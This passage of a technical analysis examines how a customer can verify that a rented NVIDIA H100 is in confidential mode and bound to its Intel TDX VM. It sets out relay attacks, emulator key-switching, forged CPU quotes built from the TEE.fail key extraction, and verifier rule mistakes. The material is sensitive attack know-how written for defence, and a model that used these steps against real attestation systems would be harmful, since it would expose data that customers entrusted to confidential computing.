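The 7.94% comes to roughly 333,000 fields, so the firewall made more than 99% of the fields that had returned nonzero values return zero. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a hardware feature called the BAR0 decoupler, which returns zero for protected registers. Unused addresses also return zero, so neither an attacker nor the researchers can tell which addresses are worth attacking.

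The result comes from one type of server, with H100s running VBIOS version 96.00.61.00.01. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes set a later minimum, 96.00.D9, for single-GPU confidential mode on the H100, so the set of exposed registers may have changed. The team did not scan the GPU in developer mode, and doing so would help settle which of NVIDIA's two descriptions is right.

A similar scan run inside the VM would not confirm that the mode is on if the host is malicious. Mostly zeros would suggest that it is, but the host controls how the VM's register reads reach the device, and it could intercept them and return zeros itself.

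### Where the mode appears in signed evidence

The hospital might expect the verifier's result to contain a field called something like "confidential mode: on". It doesn't. Version 3.0 of NVIDIA's published claims has 31 entries for each GPU, and none of them is named for the mode. Three come close:

- `secboot`, which is true if secure boot is enabled
- `dbgstat`, which is "enabled" or "disabled" according to the state of the GPU's debug facilities
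- `measres`, which is "success" if the measurements in the GPU report match the reference values

Secure boot means that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It applies to the chip's start-up in general, so a GPU with confidential mode off can have it too. Debug status is more relevant, but NVIDIA's definition doesn't mention developer mode, and the definitions of both claims omit where the verifier gets their values. An H100 with confidential mode off could plausibly have secure boot enabled and debug facilities disabled.

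The remaining way to confirm the mode is to check the measurements. Some of the 64 records in the GPU report are hashes of the GPU's configuration, which differs between modes. The reference values describe the configuration that NVIDIA accepts for confidential computing, so a GPU in another mode should produce at least one record that doesn't match. According to NVIDIA's release notes, GPUs started in developer mode "will be clearly identified, and the attestation will fail". The notes make no such statement about a GPU with confidential mode off. The comparison should fail there too, since more of the configuration differs, but anyone building a verifier should test this on a real card.

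The hospital can therefore only infer the mode. It learns that the configuration matched NVIDIA's list, and it relies on NVIDIA to have listed only acceptable configurations. The result doesn't identify the record that depends on the mode. Version 1.0 results from NVIDIA's remote service could include the positions of mismatched records, with their measured and expected values, so an engineer could have attested the same card in two modes and seen which records changed. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't list those fields.

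### What the GPU signs and what the driver reads

The signed part is the GPU report, which NVIDIA's description of its Python verifier identifies as a standard SPDM measurement response.

Google Cloud tells users to confirm the mode by running `nvidia-smi conf-compute -f` inside the VM. The command prints "CC status: ON". This is a sensible way to catch an accidental misconfiguration, but it is as weak a defense against a dishonest host as checking the model name that `nvidia-smi` prints. Both values come from the driver, and neither is signed.

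The signed and unsigned items are easy to confuse because the driver's management library delivers both. It gives the Python verifier the certificates and the signed report, along with the unsigned driver version. The certificates and the report can pass safely through untrusted software because any change breaks a signature. The driver version has no such protection until the verifier compares it with the version in the signed report.

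The ready state is also unsigned. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) describes it as the driver's record of whether the infrastructure has passed attestation, but software in the VM can set it without any check.

### Reports made for another purpose

A GPU can produce signed evidence for people who aren't using confidential computing. For example, the operator of a large data centre can check whether every GPU runs approved firmware by requesting evidence out of band, over the server's management connection instead of through a driver in a VM. This evidence is genuine and fresh. If a verifier gave it a favourable result, a host could pass that result to the hospital, which might take it as approval of a confidential GPU.

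Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a remedy in a draft standard for confidential VMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for a verifier's result, covering the CPU quote, the VM and its GPUs. One of the GPU claims, `ear_nvidia_purpose`, gives the context of the check. Its value in the paper's sample is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", which means a confidential GPU that exchanges data with the VM through a bounce buffer. The hospital would require that exact value and reject a result made for fleet monitoring.

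The claim would also come closer than anything yet to a readable statement of the mode. But neither the July 2026 version nor the May version from Kostal and colleagues lists the permitted values, so it isn't clear which value a GPU in developer mode would get. The draft also puts the purpose outside both of its groups of claims, those copied from the GPU's evidence and those the verifier adds. The host can't change the purpose if it comes from something the GPU signed, but if the verifier fills it in according to which service received the request, the host might submit a monitoring report to the confidential computing service and get the label it wants.

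Kostal and colleagues include debug and secure-boot claims for the VM but not for the GPU. The GPU part has an overall status and an optional set of scores for the GPU's configuration, software and hardware. A relying party that moves to this format from NVIDIA's version 3.0 claims will have to replace its debug and secure-boot rules, because the new format lacks the claims they check. The document is a work in progress, and the July version expires in January 2027.

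### What two verifiers conclude

A careful verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the model, and makes sure that the GPU runs a test program. But it also requires that the measurement result is successful, debug facilities are disabled and secure boot is enabled, and it knows which mode the customer rented.

| Actual mode | Careless verifier | Careful verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Accepts, because the identity is genuine and the program runs | Rejects, because the measurements should not match or because it gets no report |
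| On | Accepts | Accepts |
| Developer | Accepts, because the program runs and the ready state is already set | Rejects, because the measurements do not match |
| Protected PCIe | Accepts and treats the GPU as a single protected device | Accepts only if the customer rented the whole server and the evidence covers all eight GPUs and four switches |

The careless verifier accepts every row, so its result doesn't show which mode the GPU is in. A test on an honest host would not reveal this flaw, because a correctly configured GPU passes both verifiers.

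The protected PCIe row is the least certain. NVIDIA states that attestation in this mode measures the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches, and it supplies a separate verifier for the mode. Its documentation does not specify what the single-GPU verifier returns for one GPU taken from such a server. Version 3.0 has an optional claim that lists the GPU's connections to switches. A customer who rented a single GPU could reject a result that contains this claim.

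None of this rules out a relay, so the careful verifier's conclusions apply only to the GPU that signed the report.

### Accepting developer mode

Developer mode is the wrong mode most likely to get through by accident. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user points out that an example in NVIDIA's deployment guide sets the GPU to developer mode, asks whether full mode is possible, and is told that it is. The user then reports that the driver fails with an error when an H800, a variant of the H100, is in full mode. Someone in that position would be tempted to go back to developer mode, which worked.

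An operator might also turn on developer mode to tune a model's speed and forget to turn it off. The setting can persist on the card, so the next customer could receive the GPU still in developer mode.

The ready state offers no protection here, because developer mode sets it automatically. NVIDIA's *CC GA Release Notes* for an earlier version of the software listed this as a known issue, and the August 2025 notes still do. The workaround in both is to attest the GPU before doing any work. In developer mode attestation will fail, as it should, but the driver does not wait for the result.

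### Treating a missing claim as a pass

NVIDIA has published three versions of its claims, and a rule written for one can fail silently on another. The version 1.0 list for the local verifier has neither `dbgstat` nor `secboot`, so a rule that only rejects GPUs whose `dbgstat` is "enabled" would pass a GPU that lacks the claim. A rule that accepts a GPU only if `dbgstat` is "disabled" rejects it whether the claim is "enabled" or missing.

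NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for training a model on data held by several organisations, has a sample policy in the version 1.0 format. The policy requires a list of claims to be true, including that a GPU is available and that its certificate chain is valid. Requiring positive values is the right approach, but a policy that uses this list cannot require the debug facilities to be off, so it has to depend on the claim that the measurements match.

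The values also differ between versions. In version 3.0, `measres` is "success" or "fail". In version 1.0 from the remote service, it is "comparison-successful" or "comparison-fail". A rule that accepts anything other than "fail" would accept "comparison-fail". A rule that demands "success" would reject a good version 1.0 result, which is inconvenient but does not cause a leak. The relying party should also require the claims version it wrote its policy for. Otherwise, whoever submits the evidence may be able to choose the version with fewer claims.

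Reference values can also be missing. In the sample result from Kostal and colleagues, the verifier found no reference values for two groups of measurements, the fuses and part of the firmware, but the GPU's overall status is still "affirming", the approving grade. The sample is only an illustration, and the draft leaves the appraisal policy to the verifier. But a relying party that reads only the overall status wouldn't know that part of the evidence went unchecked. It should check the list of unmatched items and decide in advance which ones it can tolerate.

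### Continuing after a failed check

A correct check is useless if the software ignores its result. According to NVIDIA's installation instructions, the Python verifier can set the GPU's ready state from its own result only if it has root privileges. Otherwise, it only reports the result. A start-up script might therefore run the verifier as an ordinary user and set the ready state in a separate command. If the script doesn't stop when the verifier reports a failure, the second command still runs and the GPU starts accepting work.

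Google Cloud's instructions could lead to a similar mistake, because the step that sets the ready state comes directly after the one that reads the driver's unsigned status line. Someone following the instructions by hand may well attest the GPU too, but a script that copies only those two steps would let the GPU accept work without any signed evidence.

NVIDIA's operations guide warns that if software clears the ready state after attestation, the driver fails to load and the whole VM needs a reset. Setting the ready state early and withdrawing it after a bad result is therefore awkward, and it lets the GPU process data before the result arrives. The software should set the ready state only after the check passes.

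Failures will also happen on honest hosts. Google Cloud cautions that restarting the service that keeps the driver loaded can break the secure connection and force a reboot. After a few such failures, a team may add a fallback to keep the service up, such as allowing developer mode or skipping the check after three attempts. A malicious host could trigger that fallback on purpose. It is safer to shut the VM down and start again with the same policy. The hospital should also keep its notes and keys outside the VM until a check has passed, so that a mistake in the start-up script doesn't expose them.

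## Tying the GPU's evidence to the confidential VM

A fresh nonce doesn't stop a relay, because the request for a GPU report doesn't identify the requester. An H100 in another rack will sign the hospital's nonce just as the hospital's own H100 would. Other evidence has to link the GPU to the confidential VM.

### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno described the same problem for ordinary PCs in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores hashes of the software the machine started and signs them on request. A user might use it to check that the machine is clean before typing a password. In what Parno called the cuckoo attack, malware on the PC intercepts the user's challenge and forwards it to a TPM in a clean machine that the attacker owns. That TPM correctly signs the state of the clean machine, and the malware passes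 the answer back. The user then types the password into the infected PC.

The user in this example knows that a genuine TPM signed a good report but doesn't know that the TPM is inside this PC. Parno's remedies let the user confirm this through a channel the malware can't alter, such as a hash of the TPM's key printed on the case.

The hospital can't read a label on a machine in someone else's data centre, and a dishonest host could have printed the label anyway. But the VM encrypts its data under session keys before sending it to the GPU, whereas the PC user types a password straight into the suspect machine. The VM therefore needs to know that the GPU that signed the report also holds the session keys. If that GPU does hold them, a host that forwards every message to an H100 in another building still can't read the hospital's notes, because only that GPU can decrypt them. The hospital may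 have other reasons to care where the GPU is.

### Four ways to link the evidence

The simplest link is a shared nonce, written *n* here:

1. The hospital sends *n* to a client program in the VM.
2. The client asks the CPU for a quote with *n* in the report data.
3. The client asks the GPU, through the driver, for a report that includes *n*.
4. One service verifies the quote, another verifies the GPU report, and each returns a token.
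5. The hospital checks both tokens and looks for *n* in each.

Engineers at Intel and NVIDIA planned something similar before Intel's service supported the H100. *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, describes two flows. In one, Intel's service issues a signed nonce, the client sends the GPU report directly to NVIDIA's service, and the customer receives a token from each company.

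A stricter design puts a hash of the GPU report, *G*, inside the CPU quote:

1. The hospital sends *n* to the client.
2. The client obtains *G*, which includes *n*.
3. The client computes *d* = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *G*), where ‖ means joining the two strings, and asks the CPU for a quote with *d* in the report data. SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, exactly the size of the field in a TDX quote.
4. The client sends the quote and *G* to the verifier.
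5. The verifier checks both signatures, recomputes *d* and compares it with the quote.

The GPU check can also happen entirely inside the VM:

1. The VM boots from an image that the CPU measures.
2. A program in the image picks its own nonce, obtains a GPU report and checks it against NVIDIA's root certificate and reference values.
3. If the report passes, the program sets the GPU's ready state. If not, it shuts the VM down.
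4. The program creates a key pair and puts a hash of *n* and the public key in the report data of a CPU quote.
5. The hospital checks the quote, recognises the image's measurement and encrypts its notes to the public key.

No GPU evidence leaves the VM in this local check, so the hospital relies on what it knows about the image.

The last design has the GPU sign the session itself:

1. The driver and the device exchange Diffie-Hellman public values, *A* from the driver and *B* from the device.
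2. The GPU signs the exchange, including *A* and *B*, with its attestation key.
3. Software in the VM verifies the signature and follows the certificates to NVIDIA's root.
4. Both ends derive the session keys, and data moves only under those keys.

To read the data, an emulator needs the secret behind *B*, so it has to generate *B* itself. A genuine GPU signs only exchanges in which it generated its own value, so the emulator can't get a valid signature. It can pass the messages through unchanged, but then it can't obtain the keys.

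### What a hash in the report data proves

If the verifier recomputes *d* and it matches, the CPU's signature shows that software with a certain measurement wrote *d* into the field, and the match shows that the software had *G*, or at least the hash, when it requested the quote. The CPU doesn't interpret the field's 64 bytes or check where they came from. The GPU's signature shows that a genuine H100 received *n* and had a certain configuration. Neither device has signed anything about the other, so the quote would look the same whether the software read *G* from its own GPU, a file or a web address.

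To conclude that the GPU is attached to the VM, and not just that the VM held its report, the hospital has to know that the measured software accepts reports only from its own driver and that the driver received this report from the device that holds the session keys. The hospital therefore infers attachment from the software's measurement and from the session. The hash only stops the host from swapping *G* for another report on its way out of the VM.

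A designer can also work in the other direction by deriving the GPU's nonce from the VM's public key. The GPU signs a 32-byte nonce, so the client could send the GPU SHA-256(*n* ‖ public key). The GPU report then can't be paired with another VM's quote. This takes little work and is worth doing, but it doesn't prevent a relay. The host can read or guess every public value in the hash, and even if it couldn't, it could forward the finished nonce to another GPU.

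### Three attacks on each design

| Design | Honest VM, dishonest host | Modified VM image | Forged CPU quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared nonce | Fails, because the host can replace the GPU report on the network | Caught only by the image's measurement | Fails |
| Report hash | Stops replacement on the network; a relay on the bus depends on the session | Caught only by the image's measurement | Fails |
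| Local check | Stops replacement on the network; a relay on the bus depends on the session | Caught only by the image's measurement | Fails |
| Session signature | Stops a relay on the bus, if the certificates lead to NVIDIA's root | Caught only by the image's measurement | Fails |

In the first column, the VM runs the software the hospital expects, but the host has passed through an H100 with confidential mode off. With a shared nonce, the honest client collects whatever evidence the device returns and sends it out. The host replaces the GPU part with a relayed report, and both tokens still contain *n*. If the client collects evidence without verifying it, the VM then uses the unprotected GPU.

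The report hash prevents this because the VM has already hashed the evidence from its own device. The local check also prevents it because the program rejects the GPU before anything leaves the VM. Neither design alone stops a relay on the bus.

A modified image can undo any of the four. It can fetch a report from elsewhere and hash it, skip the check and set the ready state, or complete a genuine session with a GPU and then copy the keys into shared memory for the host. The GPU's evidence doesn't help because it doesn't cover the kernel driver, which holds the session keys. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the user who loaded a modified driver suggested covering the driver in the CPU's attestation, perhaps through dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks a read-only disk against a known hash. The hospital needs the CPU's measurement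 to include that hash.

A host that can forge a CPU quote doesn't need a confidential VM. It runs its own software in ordinary memory, opens a session with a genuine H100 in confidential mode, and requests a report with the hospital's nonce. Then it writes the matching hash into a quote and signs it with a stolen CPU key, like those the TEE.fail researchers extracted in 2025. Everything the GPU signed is true, but the software at the other end of the session belongs to the host.

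The session signature can't prevent this because it authenticates the GPU to the driver, not the driver to the GPU. NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, part of its open-source driver, contains code for the driver to present its own certificate. That certificate could prove that the requester is a confidential VM only if no one outside the VM had its private key, and the host can also obtain anything that ships with a public driver.

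### Whether the handshake authenticates the GPU

In the first column of the table, the outcome depends on the session, which in turn depends on what the driver checks during the SPDM handshake. NVIDIA publishes that code. In a version with copyright dates up to 2024, the driver opens a connection, confirms that the connection has the expected attributes, fetches the device's certificates and runs the key exchange. It uses libspdm, an open-source implementation of SPDM that lets a driver supply its own function for checking the certificates.

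The function that NVIDIA registers with libspdm to verify the certificate chain only returns "true", so it accepts any chain. According to a comment, the "Verifier is responsible for verifying the certificate chain" and the stub avoids compatibility problems with libspdm. According to another comment, next to the call that fetches the certificates, this step validates them. That call leads to code specific to each chip generation, which could carry out further checks.

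The handshake in this module therefore doesn't authenticate the GPU against NVIDIA's root. Under SPDM, the device still has to sign the key exchange with the private key that matches the certificate it presented. This shows that the driver shares a secret with whoever holds that key, but an emulator can generate its own key and certificate.

The SPDM session has to exist before the GPU's main firmware starts because the driver encrypts every boot command after the handshake, according to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*. The verifier authenticates the GPU only after it has booted, so until then the driver sends firmware and set-up commands to a device it can't identify. This is tolerable because none of that is the customer's data.

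A proposed Linux patch, *lib: rspdm: Support SPDM certificate validation* (Francis, 2026), divides the work in a similar way. The kernel checks that a device's certificate chain is correct, uses supported signatures and isn't on the kernel's blacklist, and programs outside the kernel decide whether to trust the root. The kernel checks more than NVIDIA's stub does, but an emulator with a well-formed home-made chain would also pass.

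Two other settings in NVIDIA's module affect relays. The driver doesn't check how long the device takes to return its cryptographic responses, so the delay from forwarding them won't end the handshake. The driver also doesn't request a summary of the GPU's measurements in the key exchange, although SPDM allows one. The GPU's signature on the exchange therefore covers its key and the Diffie-Hellman values but not its measurements, so the hospital has to get the configuration from the separate report.

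### Whether the same key signed the report

Deferring the certificate check to the verifier is safe only if the verifier examines the certificate that the device used in the handshake. Otherwise an emulator could use one identity for the session and another for attestation:

1. The host puts an emulator where the VM expects its GPU.
2. The emulator signs the key exchange with its own key. The driver accepts the certificate, and the emulator now has all 44 session keys.
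3. The verifier in the VM asks for the GPU's certificates and a report. The emulator obtains both from a genuine H100 elsewhere, with the right nonce in the report, and returns them.
4. The verifier approves the report, the VM sets the ready state, and the driver encrypts the hospital's notes with keys that the emulator holds.

A verifier can't detect the switch from the report. Under the SPDM standard, the signature on a measurement response covers the measurement messages and, from version 1.2, the opening negotiation, but not the Diffie-Hellman values. A verifier outside the VM that sees only the report can't tell which session it came from, so the comparison has to happen inside the VM.

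The handshake code in NVIDIA's module doesn't compare the device's certificate chain from the handshake with the chain given to the verifier, but it reserves a place for the handshake chain alongside the session's other data. If the driver gives the verifier that stored chain, the verifier receives the emulator's certificates and rejects them. If the driver asks the device for the chain again and doesn't compare the two, the attack could work. Gu and colleagues write that the verifier retrieves the attestation certificate from the GPU, which is consistent with either case.

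There is some evidence that the keys have to match. The user in the thread on driver measurements says the driver requests the report through the libspdm function `libspdm_get_measurement_ex`. In the published library, this function verifies a signed response against the certificate it already holds for the device. If NVIDIA's driver calls the function unaltered and with the certificate from the handshake, a report from any other GPU would fail verification inside the driver, and step 3 would not work.

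But NVIDIA has already replaced one of the library's checks with a stub, and the code that fetches certificates and reports is specific to each generation of chip. The driver probably ties the two keys together on the H100, but the shared module doesn't establish this. A hospital that relies on this link should have someone read the Hopper code for the exact driver version in its image. It would be better still if the program that checks the GPU compared the two public keys and stopped if they differ. That would take a few lines of code, provided the driver exposes the key from the handshake.

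### The ready state

The comparison of the two keys belongs with the other checks that a correct program finishes before it sets the GPU's ready state.

The hospital can't see the ready state from outside. The CPU quote covers the image, but a quote taken before the GPU check looks the same as one taken after it unless the software records the check's result in the quote. A relying party that releases keys on the first valid quote may therefore release them to a VM that hasn't yet checked its GPU. That is acceptable only if the image always runs the check before it uses the keys.

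TDX offers a way to make the check visible. Each confidential VM has four runtime measurement registers of 48 bytes, which software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ hash of the event)

The program could extend a register with the result of the GPU check and the GPU's public key before it asks for the quote. The hospital would compute the expected value and compare it with the one in the quote. Someone who broke into the VM later could add events but couldn't remove the one already recorded. Intel's sample composite token shows zeros in the last of these registers, so the software in that example recorded nothing there.

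A modified image could write the same event without performing the check, so the hospital should verify the boot chain's measurements before relying on the event.

### Intel's composite and GPU-only tokens

Intel's composite token is more like the shared nonce than its name suggests. In the combined flow that Yeluri and colleagues describe, the client gets a signed nonce from Intel's service and passes it to the GPU driver. They recommend the single token over separate ones for convenience, because the customer has to make only one call.

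Once Intel has signed the token, its single signature prevents anyone from replacing the GPU part. But the signature covers what the service received, and it can't prove that the CPU and GPU evidence came from the same machine. In Intel's sample, the data accompanying the CPU's part of the token contains a nonce and a public key, but no hash of the GPU evidence.

Intel allows the GPU to be remote, in which case the GPU driver has to run on the same server as the GPU. The driver that shares keys with the GPU is then outside the confidential VM that the CPU quote describes. A token for this arrangement could still pass every check, so a hospital that needs a GPU attached to its VM can't tell from the token whether it has one.

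A customer can strengthen the scheme by writing a client that adds a hash of the GPU reports to the CPU's data, next to the public key. The hospital would then need the original reports to recompute the hash, because Intel's sample token contains claims about the reports but not the reports themselves.

The GPU-only flow protects the relying party less. Intel's Python client collects the evidence and generates the nonce itself, so a matching nonce is no protection if the host runs the client. The hospital can't easily fix this in the verifier's policy, because Intel lists the GPU nonce as an informational claim and doesn't recommend using it there. The hospital has to choose the nonce itself and compare it in its own code.

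Intel's sample composite token expires 300 seconds after issue. This limits how long a stolen token is useful, but a relay takes a fraction of a second, so it can finish before the token expires.

### Manifold's nested quotes

Manifold Labs runs Targon, a marketplace where anonymous owners rent out their servers, so it has to assume that any host may be hostile. Its design, published with Intel engineers in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), combines the report hash with a measured image.

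Manifold builds each VM image itself and encrypts the disk with a key unique to that VM. It calculates in advance what the CPU should measure when the image boots, and a key service releases the disk key only to a VM whose quote matches. This first quote covers the boot chain but not the GPUs, which software inside the VM attests after boot and then again about every 72 minutes.

In each round, a validator, which is a separate party, sends a nonce. The VM's software runs NVIDIA's attestation tool, combines the result with information about the server, and embeds this in the user data of a new TDX quote. Patidar and colleagues call the result a single cryptographic proof. The user data field holds 64 bytes, far too few for a GPU report, so the quote presumably contains a hash, and the full evidence is sent with it. The key service has Intel verify the quote, then compares the measurements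 and validates the GPU evidence itself. The server receives work only if every check passes.

This closes the gap in Intel's sample. The host can't replace the GPU report after the VM has produced the quote, and it can't easily alter the program that produces the quote, because that program sits on an encrypted disk behind a measured boot. But the nesting can't show where the program's GPU evidence came from. The design relies on NVIDIA's driver and on the match between the session key and the report key for that.

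Patidar and colleagues don't discuss an attacker who relays fresh GPU evidence from another machine. Their table of attacks covers disk tampering, VMs moved to other hardware, altered boot chains, GPU memory inspection and replayed attestation. Yet their attacker controls the hypervisor and can collude with other providers, and so would have genuine GPUs to relay from. They assume that NVIDIA's attestation reports a device's state correctly, but that doesn't rule out the attack, because a relayed report is correct about a different device.

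Manifold also ties each VM to the network address from which it first attested successfully, and refuses its requests from any other address. This makes the VM harder to move, but it doesn't help tie the GPU's evidence to the VM, because the VM sends that evidence in its own messages, from its own address.

For now, the relying party in this system is Manifold. Patidar and colleagues leave letting customers verify the VMs themselves for future work, so a hospital renting through Targon would depend on Manifold's account of its own checks.

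### The claim that everything is bound

The draft token format from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA has a field for the fact the hospital wants. Kostal and colleagues define `ear_all_submods_bound` as a string that indicates whether all the components in the token are "provably bound to each other". It can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and is "true" in the sample token.

The draft's introduction expects relying parties to release secrets only when the verifier has established that the components are bound and trusted, but the draft gives no test for this, and the claim is optional. One verifier could issue "true" because it had recomputed a hash in the report data, and another because the evidence arrived in a single request. The May version had the same wording. At that time, the Internet Engineering Task Force's website listed the document as an individual draft that no working group had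 adopted.

The sample doesn't suggest a method either. The top-level nonce, the GPU's nonce and the nonce in the VM's own data are all different, and the sample omits the format's optional field for a nonce shared by all components. The values are only illustrative, but with these values, the "true" in the sample can't be based even on a shared nonce.

The format carries most of what a stronger test would need. It includes the CPU quote's report data and, optionally, the GPU public key that the verifier used to check the GPU report. Software in the VM could put a hash of the public key from its SPDM session into the report data, and the verifier could compare it with a hash of the key used to check the GPU report. "True" would then mean that software with a known measurement held a session with the same GPU that produced the evidence. The hospital would still have to trust the measured driver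 to supply the correct public key from the session.

The claim's values are strings, so a Rego rule has to require the exact string "true". A rule that only names the claim would also accept "false" and "unknown". NVIDIA's example rule for the measurement result has the same fault. The hospital should also ask whoever runs the verifier what test determines the claim's value, and treat the claim as unproved if there's no answer.

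### Binding the customer's own connection

Even a perfect link between the VM and the GPU doesn't protect the hospital's notes if they are sent to the wrong place. The hospital connects over TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and cloud companies often end TLS connections at a gateway before passing requests on. A host that controls the gateway could read the notes and forward them to the genuine VM. The quote would still be valid, the GPU genuine and the summaries correct.

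Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that took the H100 apart, call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. It is the cuckoo attack with the hospital in place of the PC user. They identify two sets of resources, either of which is enough to carry it out. In the first, the attacker can pass the client's identity checks and use a live protected environment that the client's policy accepts. The hospital would be exposed to this if it accepted any genuine confidential VM without checking the measurement. In the second, the attacker copies the secret that the evidence attests to and uses it on an ordinary machine.

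The usual defence, RA-TLS, ties the server's TLS key to the hardware's evidence, much as the hospital's VM puts a hash of its public key in the report data. But the key is long-lived, so anyone who extracts it can handle new connections from an ordinary machine and present current evidence for the same public key, even when the nonce is fresh.

TLSLatch, a system built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, attests the new Diffie-Hellman value that a TLS 1.3 server picks for each full handshake. It gets evidence that the value came from inside the confidential VM, and it holds back the client's outgoing data until that evidence passes verification. Someone who stole the server's long-term key would still lack the secret for the current connection. The system requires no changes to applications or certificates. On a server with Hygon's confidential VMs, a Chinese counterpart to AMD's and Intel's, it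 cut the time for a 1 KB request by 57% to 66% compared with an attested tunnel wrapped around ordinary TLS. TLSLatch protects only the connection between the customer and the VM, so the VM still has to check its own GPU.

The hospital's channel and the GPU evidence can share the CPU quote's one free field. With *K* as the public key for the hospital's connection and *P* as the GPU's public key from the SPDM session, the client could write

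report data = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *K* ‖ *P* ‖ SHA-384(*G*))

and send the parts along with the quote. The hospital recomputes the hash, verifies *G*, and confirms that *P* is the key that signed it. It also confirms that the image's measurement belongs to software that fills in these values honestly, and that its own connection uses *K*. Each part needs a fixed length or a length prefix. Without one, two different sets of values could join into the same string, and the hash would no longer say which of them the VM meant.

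## Judging what survives when the CPU's attestation key is stolen

A forged CPU quote defeats all four of the binding designs above. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed that forging one is cheap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, describes how they took the necessary key from an Intel server and then passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation while running the work with no protection.

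### Forging an Intel quote

To steal the key, an attacker needs physical access to a server and a device attached to its memory bus, which carries encrypted data between the CPU and the memory modules. Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who watches the bus can learn secrets from the repetitions without breaking the cipher. Intel's older SGX chips for PCs used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server design can protect 1 TB. An earlier estimate put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

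The attackers stole the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel certifies this key for each platform, and the platform uses it to certify the attestation key that signs CPU quotes. With the stolen key, they certified an attestation key of their own and could then sign any TDX quote they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post by a practitioner at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that one forged quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as "UpToDate", the highest trust level in Intel's scheme. The server whose key was stolen had the same status, so requiring current firmware doesn't block quotes forged with a stolen key.

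An attacker can also buy an Intel server, extract its key and then use that key to forge quotes on any computer. Even if the hospital's own server is physically secure, someone on the network path could answer in its place with a quote signed by a different machine's key.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys that the OpenSSL library was using inside a confidential VM. They did not extract AMD's attestation key or forge an AMD quote. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* correctly lists SEV-SNP beside TDX among the systems whose keys an attacker can extract, but the keys from the two systems are of different kinds.

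That could still be enough to expose the hospital's notes. A host that extracted the VM's key for customer connections could carry out the endpoint-substitution relay that Gu, Chen and colleagues describe. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network for private contracts, in a similar way on Intel hardware. They read a node's private key directly from its protected memory and used it to obtain the network's master key, without needing the attestation key.

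### From the forged quote to the GPU

For the GPU experiment, Chuang and colleagues used dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running ordinary software containers inside TDX VMs. They ran two applications built on dstack, a Jupyter notebook host and a front end for a language model, without any hardware protection. Both still passed NVIDIA's attestation because the researchers presented GPU evidence from a different computer as their own.

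Against the hospital, the same attack would go like this:

1. The attacker starts the application on an ordinary machine, where anyone with administrator access can read its memory.
2. The hospital sends a nonce.
3. The attacker forwards the nonce to a genuine H100 in confidential mode somewhere else and gets back a signed GPU report.
4. The attacker writes a CPU quote containing the measurements that the hospital expects, with the attacker's own public key in the report data, and signs it with the forged attestation key.
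5. The verifier finds a valid chain to Intel, a valid chain to NVIDIA, the right measurements and the right nonce.
6. The hospital encrypts its notes to the attacker's key.

The attacker doesn't need to own the H100, because anyone who rents a confidential GPU controls the VM it is attached to and can ask the GPU to sign any nonce. Once the attacker has the CPU key, getting the GPU half of the evidence costs about as much as a short rental.

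### What the result says about the GPU

An NVIDIA report doesn't identify a confidential VM, so it can be paired with any CPU quote. The researchers exploited this without extracting an NVIDIA key, altering firmware or reading protected GPU memory, and the report they presented was accurate about the GPU that signed it.

The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a relay works against an honest VM. When the quote is genuine, the hospital knows which software is running, and that software can check the GPU at the other end of its own SPDM session. With a forged quote, that software never runs, so it makes no difference whether NVIDIA's driver compares the session key with the key that signed the report.

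| What the hospital wants to know | After a forged CPU quote |
|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine and of the stated model | Still true of the GPU that signed the report |
| That GPU is in confidential mode | Still true of the GPU that signed the report |
| The expected software is running | Unknown, because the attacker chose the measurements |
| The GPU is attached to the hospital's VM | Unknown, and there may be no VM |
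| The data goes only to that GPU | Unknown, because the attacker decides where data goes |
| The public key belongs to protected software | Unknown, because the attacker chose the key |

An attacker with the CPU's stolen attestation key has to forge only one of the two companies' signatures, because they can get a genuine GPU signature from a rented machine. Stealing the GPU key instead would also work for a malicious host, since an emulator with that key could sit on the bus of a real confidential VM and receive whatever the VM sends to its GPU. A composite attestation result is therefore no stronger than the weaker of its two keys.

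### Which bindings fail, and which might hold

The shared nonce, the report hash and the signed session all fail because the attacker can carry out the VM's side of each. A check inside the VM fails because the quote describes a program that never ran. TDX's runtime registers don't help because the attacker fills them in along with the rest of the quote.

An attacker who can sign quotes would pass even a check on a hash that combines the nonce, the hospital's connection key, the GPU's session key and the GPU report, since the attacker can supply a consistent set of all four. A more elaborate hash stops more attacks only when the host can't sign quotes.

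Manifold's nested design has the same dependence, since the CPU signs the combined proof that Patidar and colleagues describe. A forger who knew the expected measurements could also get the disk key from the design's key service and open the encrypted disk, unless the service restricts which processors can request the key.

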